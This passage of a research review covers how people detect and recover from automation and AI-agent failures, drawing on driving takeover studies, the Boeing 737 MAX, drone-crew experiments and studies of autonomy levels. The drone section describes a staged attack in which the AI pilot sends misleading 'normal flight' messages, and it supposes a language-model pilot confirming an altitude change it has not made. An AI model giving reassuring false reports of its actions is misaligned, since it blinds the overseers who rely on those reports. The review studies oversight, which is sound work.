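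The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues analysed only how quickly drivers took over. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cites it as showing that longer time budgets improve how well they do so. That claim fits better with an earlier review of eleven studies by Radlmayr and Bengler, which Zhang and colleagues cite.

Other delays have less to do with caution. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average, while looking at something without holding it added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers responded about a second faster the second time they had to take over than the first. This makes the overall average response time too short, because 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under several conditions, while a driver on the road may not have had to take over for months.

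The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, the same mistake as leaving unnoticed failures out of an average detection latency. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their results can't be used to set a safe time budget, because crashes come from the slowest responses, not average ones.

Takeover times can vary widely when nothing is urgent. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton. They asked 26 drivers to take control of the car at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions. Claims Journal (2017) reports that the drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A system that allowed ten seconds would hand the car to some of them before they were ready.

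Meta-analyses disagree about some of the factors that affect takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found that surrounding traffic slowed takeovers by about half a second, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time* associates heavier traffic with shorter times across 51 studies. Traffic gives drivers more to check but can also make a situation more urgent, so the result may depend on which studies a review includes. The 51-study review also associates takeover alerts with a 64.7% reduction in takeover time, a far larger effect than the 0.58 seconds in the earlier meta-analysis.

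### Eyes on the hazard, hands on the wheel

Drivers can see a hazard clearly and still fail to understand that they have to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a car that appeared to drive itself very reliably. In two of them, with 76 drivers, the car was a Volvo secretly driven by someone in the back seat (a Wizard of Oz study). The researchers had told participants that the system had limits, including objects in the lane, and had instructed them to intervene whenever necessary.

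After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag about 60 metres ahead. The drivers had roughly 3 seconds to react, although they could have glimpsed the object a few seconds earlier as they came over a crest. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used videos of these drivers to time when each one looked surprised, touched the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed generally did each of these later, and some hit the object without touching the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues also summarise an analysis in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. These drivers had seen the object but wrongly predicted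 how the car would respond.

Thirty of the 76 drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and received reminders if they let go for more than 5 seconds. This made no difference to how quickly they responded or how often they crashed. Keeping a hand on the wheel can shorten the time a driver needs to act, because she doesn't have to reach for it, but not the time she needs to understand the situation. If she thinks the car is about to steer round an obstacle, she has no reason to turn the wheel herself. A touch sensor can therefore detect that she is ready to act, but not whether she knows she needs to.

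European rules at the time of the study nevertheless required cars to display a warning if the driver let go of the wheel for 15 seconds and to add a sound after 30. Such a rule may prevent people from sleeping or climbing into the back seat, but this experiment gives little reason to think it helps an attentive driver recognise what the car has missed.

A NATO working group, cited by the National Academies committee, lists five conditions for meaningful human control of an AI system. People need freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave. The drivers who crashed were free to override the car at any moment, and most of the other drivers found time to do so, but those who crashed did not correctly predict what the car would do.

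Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because participants rated their trust afterwards, when those who had done nothing could infer that they must have been relying on the car. The setting may also have encouraged drivers to wait, since on a test track with a researcher in the car, they could reasonably doubt that anyone would let them hit something dangerous.

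A simulator study suggests that the gap between seeing and acting also occurs beyond that test track. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, partly automated driving did not consistently change how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, but it significantly delayed their first relevant manoeuvre compared with manual driving.

### Response times and the Boeing 737 MAX

The most consequential wrong estimate of a response time concerned the Boeing 737 MAX. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional automation that lowered the nose if a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS needed a high reading from only one of the aircraft's two sensors,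 and on both flights the left sensor read far too high.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined how Boeing had expected pilots to respond if MCAS activated when it should not have. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an uncommanded movement, act immediately to reduce the forces on the controls, and follow the procedures they had memorised. Partly because of these assumptions, Boeing classed unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

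The House Transportation Committee (2020) reports that federal guidelines assumed an "immediate" pilot response to this condition would come within 4 seconds, but that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to diagnose it and respond in a simulator, and had described the result as "catastrophic". CBS News reports that Boeing had this result as early as 2012 and has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, Boeing eventually settled on an assumed response time of 4 seconds or less, which helped keep the failure in the "major" category.

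One test pilot's slow response should have prompted a larger test, though it doesn't establish how long pilots in general need. The tests that Boeing did use in its hazard assessment were also easier than the real failure. Boeing moved the stabiliser (the adjustable surface on the tail) as MCAS would have done, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor that caused the movement. Pilots in the simulator saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and watched the nose drop.

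The crews of the two accident flights also had other signs to interpret. The captain's control column shook from around take-off to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. These signs came from the same faulty sensor, but the crews had to work that out while flying the aircraft. Boeing had in effect timed the response to a single symptom with a fairly clear cause, whereas the crews faced several symptoms that suggested different causes.

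On the Ethiopian flight, the first automatic nose-down movement lasted 9 seconds, and the captain began to counter it with the trim switches about 3 seconds after it ended. That is about 12 seconds after the movement began, three times the assumed figure. The comparison is rough because he may already have been pulling on the control column, and using the trim switches doesn't show that he had diagnosed the failure.

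MCAS also made it easy to mistake a temporary fix for a permanent one. When a pilot used the trim switches, the nose-down movement stopped and the pilot could reverse it. If the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again 5 seconds later. Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a memorised procedure. But these crews faced a movement that stopped whenever they corrected it and then came back.

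In about 6 minutes, the Lion Air aircraft trimmed itself nose-down more than 20 times. The crew countered each movement, though only partly for the last few. Each correction was a reasonable response to the latest movement and matched Boeing's assumption that pilots would promptly re-trim the aircraft, but it didn't prevent the next movement.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After countering several movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain switched off the electric trim with two cutout switches. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. This test was risky, but it confirmed that the electric trim was producing the movement. After landing, he reported the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light to an engineer. The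 successful recovery had not fixed the original cause, and the sensor readings were still faulty on the next flight.

The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches soon after the second movement, and the flight data suggest that they used them. This stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser, but the nose was still trimmed downwards, so the crew had to keep pulling on the control column. The Lion Air accident crew had done the opposite, repeatedly reversing MCAS's effect without removing its source. About 32 seconds before the Ethiopian aircraft hit the ground, the data show two brief attempts to raise the nose with the electric trim, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS activated again 5 seconds later.

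These accounts rest on preliminary reports, and the NTSB stresses that its own report does not analyse the accident pilots' actions, so the accounts can't show how either crew understood the failure. But pilots on all three flights responded differently from how Boeing had assumed they would, and the NTSB saw a need for a standard way of testing such assumptions.

### Timing the diagnosis itself

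Very few studies measure how long people take to diagnose a machine's failure after they notice it. Takeover studies stop timing at the first action. The motorway study measures how long understanding takes, but nothing in its videos has failed. The test pilot's 10 seconds cover both diagnosis and response. Relaxation time, the measure from the drone-crew experiments, doesn't show what the crew believed was wrong.

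Timing evidence is scarcest for supervising several robots at once and for finding the faulty step in a long record of an agent's actions, two jobs that matter a great deal with current AI systems. Neither has timing evidence remotely comparable to the 129 driving studies, so anyone planning such work has to estimate how long it will take.

Suppose a supervisor needs 4 minutes to diagnose a stalled robot while four others keep working, and each of the others fails on average once every 30 minutes. If the failures are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one more robot will fail before she has finished. That failure then goes unnoticed while she finishes diagnosing the first. If the robots failed a tenth as often, the chance would drop to about 5%, but she would also have had less practice at diagnosing failures.

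Suppose an agent has taken 400 steps and produced a report with a wrong total. Reading the whole log at 10 seconds a step would take 67 minutes. If a reviewer can tell at any point in the log whether the total is still right, she can check the middle, discard the half that can't contain the error, and repeat. Finding the error this way takes at most nine checks, or 9 minutes if each takes a minute.

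The shortcut works only if the error stays visible after it enters the work and she can recognise a correct intermediate result. It is much less useful if the agent misread the request at the first step and then carried out the wrong task consistently. Finding the faulty step also doesn't show her how far the failure reaches, because the same step may have changed other files that aren't in the report.

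An experiment could measure this stage by having people report when they first suspect a failure, and again when they can name the faulty step and list everything it has affected. The researcher would check their answers against the truth, so that fast but wrong diagnoses don't count as successes. The researcher could also calculate hit and false-alarm rates for the lists, and use survival analysis to include people who never found the cause. Half of the participants could have a button that pauses the agent, which would show whether people use the extra time to find the cause or simply restart the agent once the visible error is gone.

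## Recovering as a team: experiments with drone crews

A warehouse worker who finds a parcel on the wrong van can pause the sorting agent herself. In a drone crew, the photographer may see that the aircraft is too low, but only the pilot can raise it, and perhaps only the navigator knows the altitude limits. Recovery therefore depends on the right information reaching the right crew member in time. Nancy Cooke and her colleagues at Arizona State University have studied this in a series of experiments with the same simulator.

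### How a crew takes a photograph

The navigator has a map and a list of waypoints, each with altitude and airspeed limits and a radius the aircraft must be within. The photographer has a folder of good photographs for comparison.

Each photograph takes three steps. The navigator sends the pilot the next waypoint and its limits. The pilot and the photographer then agree on an altitude and airspeed that suit both the limits and the camera. For example, if a target allows 1,000 to 3,000 feet and the camera needs at least 2,500, the pilot needs to know both the range and the minimum before choosing 2,700. Finally, the photographer takes the picture and tells the others whether it is good, so they can move on.

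A mission lasts 40 minutes and has between 11 and 20 targets, which leaves two to four minutes for each. Most of the staged failures last seven minutes, so a crew that works on one until it ends loses enough time to photograph two or three other targets.

### Who played the pilot

In the first experiment, the pilots were ordinary participants, but the researchers told some navigators and photographers that their pilot was a synthetic agent. These people liked the pilot more than the other crews did, found the work less demanding and made more suggestions, but they also planned less and processed targets less efficiently. Both groups had human pilots, so these differences presumably came from what people believed about the pilot.

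The second experiment used a working program built with ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human thinking. Ten crews flew with the program as pilot, ten with an untrained participant, and ten with a trained experimenter who sent and requested information at the right moments. Crews with the trained experimenter performed best and coped best with unexpected problems. Crews with the program did as well on both counts as those with the untrained participant, but they were less efficient at each target. The program could do its own job and state what it needed, but it did not anticipate what its teammates needed.

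The next two experiments staged failures of the pilot itself, a program that a hidden experimenter imitated in both. Cooke explains in a keynote talk that this method lets developers base the machines on what human-autonomy teams need.

The experimenter also imitated the program's poor language skills. According to Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, the pilot ignored misspelt and unclear messages. Crews had a "cheat sheet" with examples of how to write to the pilot.

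### Failures in nine missions

Twenty-two crews took part in the first experiment with staged pilot failures. Each crew's navigator and photographer came for two seven-hour sessions, one or two weeks apart, and flew ten missions. The first mission had no failures. Each of the other nine had one automation failure, which removed information from someone's display, and one autonomy failure, in which the pilot misunderstood a message or acted too early.

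| Failure | What happens | What solves it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation 1 | The photographer can't see the flight data | Get the data from a teammate | 5 minutes |
| Automation 2 | The pilot can't see altitude and airspeed | The photographer supplies them | 7 minutes |
| Automation 3 | The pilot also loses time, distance and bearing | The photographer and the navigator both supply data | 7 minutes |
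| Autonomy 1 | The pilot keeps asking for information it has received | Send the target information again | 7 minutes |
| Autonomy 2 | The pilot leaves before the photograph | Notice this and direct the pilot back | 7 minutes |
| Autonomy 3 | The pilot misinterprets the altitude or airspeed | Repeat the correct figures until it adjusts | 7 minutes |

In the last ten minutes of the final mission, the researchers also staged a cyber-attack, in which the pilot flew towards an enemy site and sent misleading messages.

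A crew overcame a failure if it got a good photograph of the affected target in time. As the missions went on, crews overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures. They did badly against the cyber-attack.

Automation failures are easier to notice and to learn from. A photographer whose flight data disappear notices at once, and a pilot that has lost its altitude reading asks for it. Once the crew learns who can still see the missing data, they know whom to ask next time. But the scripted pilot did not learn from corrections. A photographer who repeated an altitude in one mission might have to do the same in the next, without knowing how many repetitions it would take.

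The order of the failures could also explain much of the decline. Grimm and colleagues give the schedule, shown here with the numbers from the table above:

| Mission | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation failure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Autonomy failure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In missions 2 to 4, crews met each kind of autonomy failure once. In missions 8 to 10, every autonomy failure was the kind the researchers rank as most complex, in which the pilot misinterprets the altitude or airspeed. If that kind was also the hardest to overcome, the success rate for autonomy failures would have fallen even if crews had stayed equally good at handling each kind. The automation failures also became somewhat more complex, which makes the crews' improvement at overcoming them more convincing.

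Crews probably improved because they had faced the same automation failures before. In the later training experiment, each automation failure occurred only once. The failures grew more complex, and crews were less likely to overcome them in the fourth mission than in the second. Experience with one kind of failure did not seem to prepare crews for a new kind.

Crews may also have learned to give up on a target when the pilot was at fault. A crew's efficiency score starts at 1,000 for each target and loses one point for every second inside the target's radius and 200 points for a missed photograph. A crew that struggles with the pilot for 400 seconds and gets its photograph scores 600, while one that leaves after 60 seconds without a photograph scores 740. *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2021) reports that crews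 saw a performance score after every mission, next to the average of earlier crews. That score covered the whole mission and gave most weight to good photographs per minute, so it too could reward moving on. Mission scores and efficiency both rose over the ten missions while recoveries from autonomy failures became rarer, as one would expect if crews were learning when to give up. The "overcome" score counts giving up as a failure to recover, although it may have been the best use of the crew's time.

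During the cyber-attack, the pilot's messages described a normal flight, so the chat gave no warning. The map and flight data contradicted the messages, but someone had to compare them while preparing for the next photograph. A pilot that answers as if it were complying also gives no sign that a correction has failed. The attack happened only once, near the end of a seven-hour session and during the busiest mission. Any unfamiliar failure would have been harder then, so deception may explain only part of the poor result.

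Demir and colleagues describe how two crews handled the final mission. In one, all three members wrote more often during each failure, and the crew overcame every failure. The other crew recovered only from the automation failure. Its navigator did not help deal with the autonomy failure, and during the attack its photographer either didn't realise anything was wrong or didn't anticipate what the others needed. The researchers could not tell which, because either could explain the photographer's silence in the chat.

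### Rigid and flexible coordination

A crew can fail because it sticks to a routine that no longer works, or because it never had one. To measure how routine a crew's communication is, the researchers record which of the three members sent a message in each minute of a mission, then look for repeated patterns.

Suppose that six minutes produce the patterns A, B, C, A, B, B, where A might mean that only the navigator wrote and B that the pilot and the photographer did. Of the 15 pairs of minutes, four match: 1 with 4, 2 with 5, 2 with 6, and 5 with 6. The first two matches form a repeated sequence, A followed by B. Determinism is the share of matches that belong to repeated sequences, which is 50% here. It is high in predictable crews and low in crews that rarely follow the same sequence twice.

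In the experiment with the working program, the crews that flew with it were the most rigid, those with an untrained human pilot were the least predictable, and those with the trained experimenter fell in between. In one example crew from each group, determinism was 52% with the program, 34% with the untrained pilot and 47% with the experimenter. The crews with the experimenter also performed best, so the researchers concluded that a crew does best with a moderate amount of routine.

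This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The trained experimenter sent information when the others needed it, which would have helped a crew whatever its pattern. The measure also treats silence as a pattern, so some of the determinism in the example with the program came from periods when nobody wrote anything. A crew with nothing to say is not rigid in the same sense as one that keeps repeating a useless procedure.

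In the 22-crew experiment, Demir and colleagues found that the best communication pattern may depend on the type of failure. Crews with more stable communication, meaning they repeated longer sequences, tended to recover from more autonomy failures but fewer automation failures. This is plausible because a crew has to keep sending the same figures to a pilot that misunderstands them, but when a display goes blank, people have to ask someone they don't usually ask.

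The patterns accounted for 28% of the variation in recovery from autonomy failures and 11% of the variation in recovery from automation failures. Both figures are probably too high. Demir and colleagues chose which measures to keep with a stepwise procedure, which tends to pick up relationships that don't recur in new data. They also treated repeated observations from the same crews as independent. Because they averaged each measure over a whole session, the results describe how a crew communicated in general more than how it behaved during a failure.

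### Pushing and pulling information

Messages also differ in whether anyone asked for them. A team member pushes information by sending it unprompted ("The next target needs 2,500 feet") and pulls it by asking ("What altitude do you need?"). A well-timed push saves a teammate from having to ask and wait, but the sender has to anticipate what the teammate needs. In all-human teams, high performers tend to push more than low performers.

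In the 22-crew experiment, the researchers classified status updates, suggestions and plans as pushes, and questions about others' status and repeated requests as pulls. They rated eight crews as high-performing, seven as medium and seven as low, based on mission scores, efficiency on targets and failures overcome. The table shows the average number of messages per minute for the high- and low-performing crews.

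| | No failure | Automation failure | Autonomy failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes, high-performing crews | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Pushes, low-performing crews | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Pulls, high-performing crews | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Pulls, low-performing crews | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

High-performing crews pushed considerably more during autonomy failures than during automation failures, while low-performing crews' rate barely changed. The high-performing crews also pulled more, although the researchers had expected them to pull less as they pushed more. These crews made about 1.5 pushes per pull in routine flight but only 1.25 during autonomy failures. Pushes replaced pulls only in missions 4 and 8, when both failures were of the most complex kind. They did not do so in mission 10, although it had the same combination of failures.

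These figures can't show that pushing helps a crew recover. The researchers classed crews as high-performing by the number of failures they overcame, so the table partly describes what crews do when they recover. Pushing is also part of the solution to some failures. When the pilot misinterprets an altitude, someone has to repeat the correct one, and that message is likely to count as a push.

Using rates creates another problem, because a faster crew can appear to push more when it sent the same number of messages. The researchers divided the number of messages by the time a crew spent on the failure. If two crews each send six pushes, and one recovers in three minutes and the other in four, their rates are 2.0 and 1.5 a minute. The researchers checked whether high-performing crews wrote more in general and found no difference in the number of messages (p = 0.80). If this check used totals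 rather than rates, its result is what we would expect if the high-performing crews were only quicker.

The pull rates have a further weakness because they include the pilot's own messages. In one autonomy failure, the pilot is scripted to ask the same question repeatedly, and each repetition counts as a pull, so some of the increase in pulling is part of the failure rather than a response to it.

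### Two kinds of training

Changing communication in some crews and not in others is a better way to test whether it helps. *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021) did this with 30 new crews, ten in each of three groups.

The control group received basic training. Crews with coordination training also learned which information each teammate could see, and their training slides encouraged them to share it. In their practice mission, the pilot sent or requested essential information after 20 seconds instead of the usual 60. The researchers hoped for entrainment, in which one member's habits spread to the rest of the team.

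Crews with trust-calibration training learned that the pilot was still in development, that it made mistakes and that they would need to be persistent with it. In their practice mission, the pilot responded slowly, and a researcher told them to resend their message because the pilot might be malfunctioning.

All the crews then flew five missions in a single seven-hour session. The first had no failures, and the other four had two each. The analysis covered four automation failures and three autonomy failures, one of which was a cyber-attack. It left out a failure that combined both kinds.

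Johnson and colleagues expected coordination training to help with automation failures and calibration training to help with autonomy failures. They had based the training on only six of the earlier 22 crews, comparing the three most effective with the three least effective. Both expectations were wrong. In the table, p is the probability of differences at least this large if the training had no effect.

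| Outcome | Test across the three groups | Which groups differed |
|---|---|---|
| Automation failures overcome | χ²(2) = 0.32, p = 0.853 | None |
| Autonomy failures overcome | χ²(2) = 6.66, p = 0.036 | Coordination better than control |
| Efficiency on targets | F(2, 934) = 3.20, p = 0.041 | Coordination better than control |
| Pushes per pull | F(2, 30) = 4.73, p = 0.016 | Coordination higher than both others |
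| Change in trust, one question | F(2, 25) = 6.67, p = 0.005 | Calibration higher than both others after the last mission |
| Change in trust, longer questionnaire | F(2, 25) = 1.64, p = 0.214 | None |

Johnson and colleagues suggest that an autonomy failure mainly requires people to keep sending timely information, which the coordination-trained crews had learned to do. An automation failure requires people to reroute information, for example through the navigator when the photographer's link to the pilot is down. The training had made crews faster at their routine but had given them no practice in changing it. This explanation fits Demir and colleagues' finding about stable communication, though Johnson and colleagues came up with it after seeing the results.

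The experiment is better evidence than the comparison of high- and low-performing crews, because the researchers decided which crews would learn to share information early. The result is still modest. Each group had only 30 attempts at an autonomy failure. The researchers tested the two kinds of failure separately, and a simple correction for running two tests would raise the p-value from 0.036 to 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The efficiency result is less precise than it looks, because the test relied on hundreds of targets but only ten crews received each kind of training.

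It is also uncertain which part of the coordination training worked. Johnson and colleagues credit the pilot's example, but the same crews had also learned from slides what their teammates could see and been encouraged to share information. If the slides were responsible, an employer could get the same benefit from a short briefing, without programming an agent to set an example. Separating the two effects would require an experiment in which some crews get only the slides and others get only the pilot's example.

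### Trust after repeated failures

In the 22-crew experiment, people trusted the pilot less after the second session than after the first (p = 0.033). The questionnaire also measured their willingness to be vulnerable to their teammates, which did not change significantly. Bhatti and colleagues found a similar drop in trust in the pilot among the 30 crews of the training experiment.

They conclude that trust between the two people tended to rise, but also report that navigators trusted photographers significantly less after the missions with failures. Their findings on communication are also inconsistent. They write in their summary that people pushed less information to the pilot when things went wrong, but their detailed results show navigators pushing more.

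The fall in trust is the more consistent result, but its cause is less certain. In both experiments, by the time people answered the later questionnaire, they had seen more failures, worked more hours and had more experience of the pilot's poor language. A group that flew the same number of missions without failures would show how much of the drop came from the failures.

The calibration-trained crews reported steadier trust, at least when they rated the single statement "I trusted the pilot", but this trust was not necessarily better calibrated. In the four missions with failures, the pilot itself failed at 4 of up to 48 targets, or about one in twelve, and there is no way to tell which point on a five-point scale matches that record. People in the other groups may have lost too much trust, or they may have started with too much and corrected it.

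Losing trust may show that a crew has noticed the failures. Demir and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which trust in the pilot stayed fairly constant in low-performing crews and declined in high-performing ones. In the training experiment, coordination-trained crews overcame more autonomy failures than the control group, but ended up trusting the pilot less than the calibration-trained crews did. An organisation that treats steady trust as evidence that its teams are coping with an agent's errors could easily reward teams that miss them.

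According to Bhatti and colleagues' summary of the data from 22 crews, moderate trust was associated with the best recovery from autonomy failures, and too much or too little trust with worse recovery. But the statistical model explained only 12% of the variation. Trust may have affected recovery, or recovery may have affected trust, since a crew that has just failed to correct its pilot has a reason to trust it less.

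Trust also had little chance to affect the outcome. Only the pilot could fly the aircraft, so a photographer who no longer trusted the pilot could either keep sending corrections or give up. Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust might help more where people have an alternative, such as taking over the task themselves.

### From scripted pilots to language models

The participants in these experiments were mostly young adults, many of them students, with about an hour of training. A professional crew would know normal flight better, so it might notice a deviation sooner. But it might also have firmer habits, which could make an unusual remedy harder to find. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

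The staged failures also didn't require the crews to work out the scope of an error, which is one of the hardest parts of recovery. Each failure had a preset duration, and most affected a single target. Someone who treated a misinterpreted altitude as a problem with that target alone was therefore right, and didn't need to ask how long the pilot had been misinterpreting altitudes or which photographs were affected. The crews' success rates measure only how well people correct the error in front of them.

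None of the four experiments used a language model, and no published study seems to have repeated them with one as the pilot. A language model would probably understand misspelt messages, might better anticipate what its teammates need to know, and should be less likely to ask the same question repeatedly.

Other failures might become harder to notice. The scripted pilot showed its misunderstandings by asking again or failing to adjust. A language model could reply "Understood, climbing to 2,500 feet" and stay at 2,000, much as GPT-4 apologised to the consultants who challenged it and kept its recommendation. An ordinary misunderstanding would then look more like the cyber-attack, because the messages would be reassuring and only the flight data would show the error. Sending the altitude again might produce only another confirmation.

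Researchers could test this in the same simulator by giving some crews a language-model pilot and others the scripted one, and having both pilots misinterpret the same altitude. They would need to record whether the photographer checks the altitude reading after the pilot confirms a change. If people with the language-model pilot check less often, they will need training to check the aircraft before they believe the reply, as well as to share information sooner.

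## How the agent's display, explanations and autonomy affect detection

Four design changes could make it easier for a drone crew's photographer to notice when the AI pilot leaves a target too early. The pilot could wait for her approval before leaving, give its reason for leaving, or state how sure it is that she has her picture. A separate monitor could also sound an alarm when the aircraft moves off too soon. Designers have tried all four in other systems, and each can backfire. She might approve without looking, accept a bad reason, take the pilot's confidence as proof that she has her picture, or stop watching the viewfinder because the alarm is silent.

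### How much the agent may do alone

Researchers often describe an agent's autonomy on a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the agent acts and ignores the person. At level 5 the agent acts only if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the agent acts first and then informs the person. Higher levels save work, but they leave fewer occasions when someone has to look at a decision.

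The experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared four ways of labelling soldiers as friendly, enemy or neutral. Its 41 participants each flew four five-minute missions with four simulated drones, which photographed the soldiers. In the manual condition, the person chose each label. In the advice condition, the drone suggested one, and in the consent condition, it selected one for the person to confirm or change. In the veto condition, the drone's label took effect at once and the person could change it afterwards, so this condition is level 7 despite its name.

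The drones flew past two targets in every mission without photographing them. They also mislabelled two others, except in the manual condition, where they did not label targets. At the end of each mission, the person picked a route without enemies for a convoy.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Reported workload | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
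| People who picked a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Under veto, people left more wrong labels uncorrected than in any other condition and found the fewest of the targets that the drones had missed. Veto's overall score, in the first row, is still almost as good as consent's because the drones were usually right. The study's description implies 26 targets per mission. If the score counts all of them, someone who did nothing under veto would have got 22 right, or about 85%. The actual average of 88.5% is 23 targets, so people improved the result by about one target when there were four errors to correct.

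The layout of the screen may explain part of this. Under consent, a new target stayed in a tab marked "urgent" until the person dealt with it. Under veto, it went straight to a tab marked "solved", and the person had to reopen it to find an error. The study can't separate the effect of letting the drone act first from the effect of the word "solved". Most participants said that veto helped them scan and monitor the drones and left them more time to catch wrong labels, although they caught fewer.

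The figures on error-catching are less secure than those in the table, because the study reports no significance test for them. The paper is also inconsistent about them. In the results section, uncorrected labels increase with each level of autonomy, but in the discussion, participants made the most corrections under consent. Veto was worst in both accounts. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of self-taken photographs were far from the average. People who took unusually many photographs were probably checking the drones closely, so this may have removed some of the most vigilant participants.

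Leaving the last step to a person has helped in other tasks too. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets for pilots who also had a monitoring task. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept control of weapon release than when the computer handled the whole targeting task. Approval prompts in today's software agents work the same way as the consent condition.

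Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, looked for a general pattern in 18 experiments. They ranked each system by its degree of automation, which is higher if the machine does more of a stage of the work or takes over a later stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people had poorer situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In a drone crew, for example, a program that displays the distance to the target analyses information, while one that decides when to leave chooses the action.

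Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails. Suppose it saves 10 seconds on every task that goes well and adds 300 seconds to every task where the machine fails. The two balance when one task in 31 fails. With fewer failures, the extra automation saves time, though average time is a poor guide if a failure could kill someone.

Johnson (2025) treats these trade-offs as clear, but Jamieson and Skraaning don't think they carry over to complex workplaces. They doubt that experimental data can predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because they regard such systems as essentially unpredictable and different in kind from simple ones. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report that the expected pattern did not appear in nuclear process control. The objection is serious because most laboratory participants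 learn a simple task in an hour or two, while plant operators have years of experience and many sources of information besides the automation. But professional operators are hard to recruit, and a small experiment can easily miss a real trade-off.

The multi-drone study also only partly fits the trade-off. People found more of the targets the drones had missed with advice or consent than in the manual condition, probably because they had more time to watch the camera feeds. Some automation helped them catch the drones' mistakes, and the disadvantage appeared only when the drones could act without an answer.

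### Showing the agent's reasoning

An agent is transparent to the extent that its display lets a person understand its intentions, reasoning, performance and plans. Transparency should help people catch errors because a bad decision is often based on information that someone else knows is wrong. If the drone pilot displayed "Leaving: photograph complete", the photographer would know at once that the pilot was mistaken.

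Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested this with RoboLeader, a software agent that helps one person manage several vehicles. Participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles. When the map showed a possible threat on the planned route, RoboLeader suggested a detour, which participants accepted or rejected. A commander sent messages saying whether the threat was real or had cleared. Participants also had to look for hostile figures in the camera feeds and answer questions about the mission. Over three missions they received 18 suggestions, 12 right and 6 wrong.

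The researchers divided 60 people into three equal groups. One group saw only RoboLeader's suggestion. Another also saw a reason for it, such as a potential roadside bomb. The last group saw the suggestion, the reason, and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the report on which the reason was based.

In a second experiment with 60 new participants, the map also showed events on the suggested detour. RoboLeader therefore gave longer reasons, which covered the events on both routes and how it had weighed them.

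The table gives the average number of mistakes per person, along with d′ and c, which were calculated for this report from the group averages. Rejecting a wrong suggestion counts as a hit, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm.

| | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no reason | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
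| Experiment 1, reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.21 | 0.23 |
| Experiment 1, reason and time | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.68 | 0.69 |
| Experiment 2, no reason | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.46 | −0.24 |
| Experiment 2, reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.51 | −0.28 |
| Experiment 2, reason and time | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.32 | −0.01 |

In the first experiment, people who saw no reason for RoboLeader's suggestions accepted more than half of the wrong ones, while people who saw a reason accepted about a fifth. Everyone had the same facts about the route, but the reason probably helped because it named the threat RoboLeader was reacting to, so people knew what to check in the commander's messages. If the commander had written that the bomb threat was over, for example, a suggestion based on that threat was clearly out of date.

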